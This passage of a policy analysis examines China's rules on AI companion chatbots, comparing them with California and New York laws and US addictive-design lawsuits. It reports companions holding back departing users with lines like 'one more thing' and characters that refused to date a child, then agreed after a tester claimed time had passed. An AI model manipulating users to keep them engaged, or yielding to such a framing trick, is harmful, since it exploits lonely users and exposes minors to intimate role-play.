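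Article 19 is much easier to apply. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and must not continue the conversation to keep the user there. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" would seem to break this rule if an ordinary goodbye counts as a request to leave. A regulator could test for violations by sending a few hundred farewells, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and would not need to prove dependence or harm.

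### Reminders, distress and minors

The measures set out different responses to different signs of trouble:

- After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to watch the time.
- If the company finds signs of over-reliance or addiction, a pop-up or similar notice must say that the content comes from AI.
- If it finds extreme emotion, the chatbot must try to calm the user and encourage them to seek help.
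- If a user clearly expresses an intention such as suicide, or faces a major financial loss, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The two-hour reminder applies to all users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) both describe it as a duty towards users who seem dependent, but the text of the rules contains no such condition.

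Some of these duties are weaker than in the draft, which would have required that users be told to pause after two hours and that a human take over the conversation when a user talked about suicide.

The rules for minors are stricter. Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and need a parent's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. They must identify minors and provide a special mode with time limits, in which parents can block characters and restrict spending. Adults, by contrast, can ignore every reminder and keep talking. Legal Daily's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) defends this difference, arguing that the law should prompt adults and protect their ability to leave rather than force them out.

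The power to shut a service down is a more serious threat than the fines, which are small. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for cases that endanger life or health and cause actual harm. Xingye and Talkie together brought in $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Beijing Daily, which cited their parent company's share prospectus. The maximum fine would be about 0.16% of that revenue.

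### Protecting users means watching them

A company has to look for distress or dependence in order to respond to it, and a manipulative company would look for the same things. Software that detects a user's loneliness could suggest that she call a friend, or it could trigger a sales offer that night. Xingye sells a record of a character's "confession" of love for 200 of its virtual diamonds, or about 2 yuan, though nobody has shown that it times such offers by users' moods.

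Xin Yanyan, a researcher interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), warns that chatbots can identify users' emotional weak points and that companies can profit from what users disclose. But she also accepts that companies have to pay attention to users' condition.

The regulator seems to have noticed the problem, because it changed the wording. The draft would have required companies to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. The final text requires them to identify "safety risks" while protecting privacy, and sets out what to do if they discover extreme emotion or dependence. This sounds less intrusive, but the difference in practice may be small, because companies must still be able to warn of over-reliance and their safety assessments must cover how they identify users in extreme situations.

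Article 16 requires companies to let users copy and delete their chats, and bars companies from passing chats to third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise. Companies also need separate consent to train models on chats that count as sensitive personal information. The draft would have required this consent for all chats. Under the final version, a company could probably still train on thumbs-up ratings of ordinary conversations, despite the risk that this teaches the model to flatter users.

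The bigger omission is that Article 16 does not require companies to use an estimate of a user's distress only to help that user. China's general privacy law does require companies to have a clear purpose for using personal data, though, and Article 8 would ban the most manipulative uses. A simpler, more direct rule would let the program that detects distress trigger help but bar it from passing its results to programs that choose replies to increase engagement or make offers.

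Software that detects users in crisis will also make mistakes. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 who were in crisis and 9,990 who were not, so about 92% of the alarms would be false. The measures limit the damage from false alarms by requiring a call to a relative only in clear emergencies, and a needless pop-up about AI does little harm.

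In *拟人化互动服务之变*, Feng (2026) quotes the law professor Zhang Linghan, who says the hardest part is that nobody has set a measurable threshold for when a service induces addiction or when a user's emotions require intervention. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) want the rules to consider users' mental state when identifying vulnerable people. That would protect some adults whom the age-based rules miss, but it would also require more monitoring.

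### What the companies did

Companies removed custom characters from three large chatbots around the time the rules began. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba removed them from Doubao and Qwen on 15 July. Yang (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, says the characters included romantic companions and recreations of the dead.

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) calls this a suspension, but the companies described it as a removal in their notices. Li (2026) reports in *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即* that Doubao let users save old chats until 15 October, while Qwen cut off access immediately. Doubao attributed the change to a "product adjustment". Zhang thinks the platforms had too many user-made characters to check and found it safer to close the feature.

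ByteDance stayed in the business and used Doubao's notice to direct users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Sixth Tone reports that other apps gained users from Doubao and Qwen. Some people probably lost a companion they cared about, while others moved to an app built entirely around companionship.

He Xin (2026), in *AI拟人化新规前夜*, describes a test of ten AI companion apps just before China's rules took effect. All ten had a minors' mode, but none fully blocked intimate role-play. Several characters refused to date a child, then agreed once the tester typed that some time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other. Chatbots on two apps agreed to chat until dawn, and neither app showed a reminder about time during the test.

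By 16 July, Maoxiang and another app, Zhumengdao, had added the two-hour reminder, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地* (2026). Zhumengdao also limited minors to 40 minutes a day and 200 yuan a month. But new users could start chatting on both apps without proving their age. When a reporter told a Maoxiang character that he was 13, a warning appeared. Another user who got the same warning could close it and keep chatting.

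A month later, The Beijing News interviewed a girl in her last year of junior high school for *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026). She had four accounts on one companion app, including three adult accounts, which offered romance and had no time limit.

### California and New York

American laws on AI companions came partly from lawsuits. Li links California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, to cases accusing Character.AI and OpenAI of harming users' health. Both that law and New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, focus on suicide and on making clear that the chatbot isn't human. The table compares the two laws, as enacted, with China's measures.

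| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reminder | Every 2 hours, about time spent | Every 3 hours for known minors, to take a break and that this is AI | Every 3 hours for everyone, that this is not a human |
| Suicide risk | Intervene and call a contact | Have a protocol and refer users to crisis services | Detect it and refer users to crisis services |
| Signs of dependence | Warning required | No specific duty | No specific duty |
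| Holding back a user who wants to leave | Banned | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Enforcement | Fines or closure | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | State can seek up to $15,000 a day |

An AI companion that begged an adult to stay would therefore break China's measures but probably neither American law. California's law may still worry companies more than China's measures, because a thousand violations would cost at least $1 million.

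### Whether reminders and time limits change use

All three sets of rules rely on reminders, and the evidence that reminders work is poor. Internal TikTok documents, made public in 2024 through a lawsuit by Kentucky, describe a test of a tool that prompted teenagers after an hour of use. Average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A companion's reminder that it is a machine might work differently from a prompt about time spent on videos, but a prompt that people can dismiss seems unlikely to do much.

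Many people will never see a reminder. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. China's reminder is also triggered only by continuous use, so someone who talked to a companion for an hour six times a day might never receive it.

Compulsory limits are not clearly better. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, examined billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell afterwards. Their data mixed adults with children, so a fall among children could have gone unnoticed. Children playing under borrowed identities would also explain the result, and Beijing Daily found young users of AI companions discussing how to use their parents' identity cards.

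In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (Zhong, 2026), education professor Yao Rong argues that pop-ups and a minors' mode don't prove that a platform has done its duty. A regulator should also ask whether the product encourages people to keep talking. For example, after about ten exchanges with a new character on Xingye, the app notified a Beijing Daily reporter that a file of "new secrets" had appeared, and charged 4 yuan to open it. This appeals to curiosity, as the "one more thing" line does, and a reminder two hours later would come too late to affect the sale.

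### Feeds and the trials over addictive design

New York has gone further in regulating feeds. Its SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 bars platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed", meaning one that ranks posts using data about the user, unless a parent consents. Notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. also require parental consent. The main duties begin 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules. The law would restrict implicit mood adaptation, since a feed that can't use a child's past behaviour can't adapt to what provokes that child, though it could still show every child the same infuriating posts.

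The lawsuits target design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law of 1996, generally prevents people from suing a platform over what its users post. Plaintiffs therefore argue that infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications are product defects regardless of what users post. But people keep scrolling only if there are posts to see, so companies reply that the real complaint is about content.

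A Los Angeles jury heard that argument in early 2026. A 20-year-old woman said that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and worsened her mental health. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. Both companies said they would appeal. It was a test case for many similar claims, but a verdict about one woman doesn't establish how often these designs cause harm.

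The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. The state had accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, so the case was less about addiction. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

### The free-speech objection

Companies also argue that choosing what to show people is speech protected by the First Amendment. The Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), saying that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to what appears in a feed. But the Court left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company that removes insults because it dislikes them is expressing a view, but it is harder to say what view X expresses when its software ranks a post higher because a particular user is likely to reply.

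Lower courts have so far only partly sided with companies. In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of a California law on addictive feeds for minors stand for the time being, but blocked its rule on displaying "like" counts. The same year, in a case over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court ruled on the question.

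A law regulating what AI companions say about love or loneliness would be easier to challenge than one requiring them to stop when the user leaves. China's Article 8 would probably face serious objections in an American court because it regulates how a chatbot talks. China's rule on leaving might fare better because it would apply whatever the chatbot was saying.
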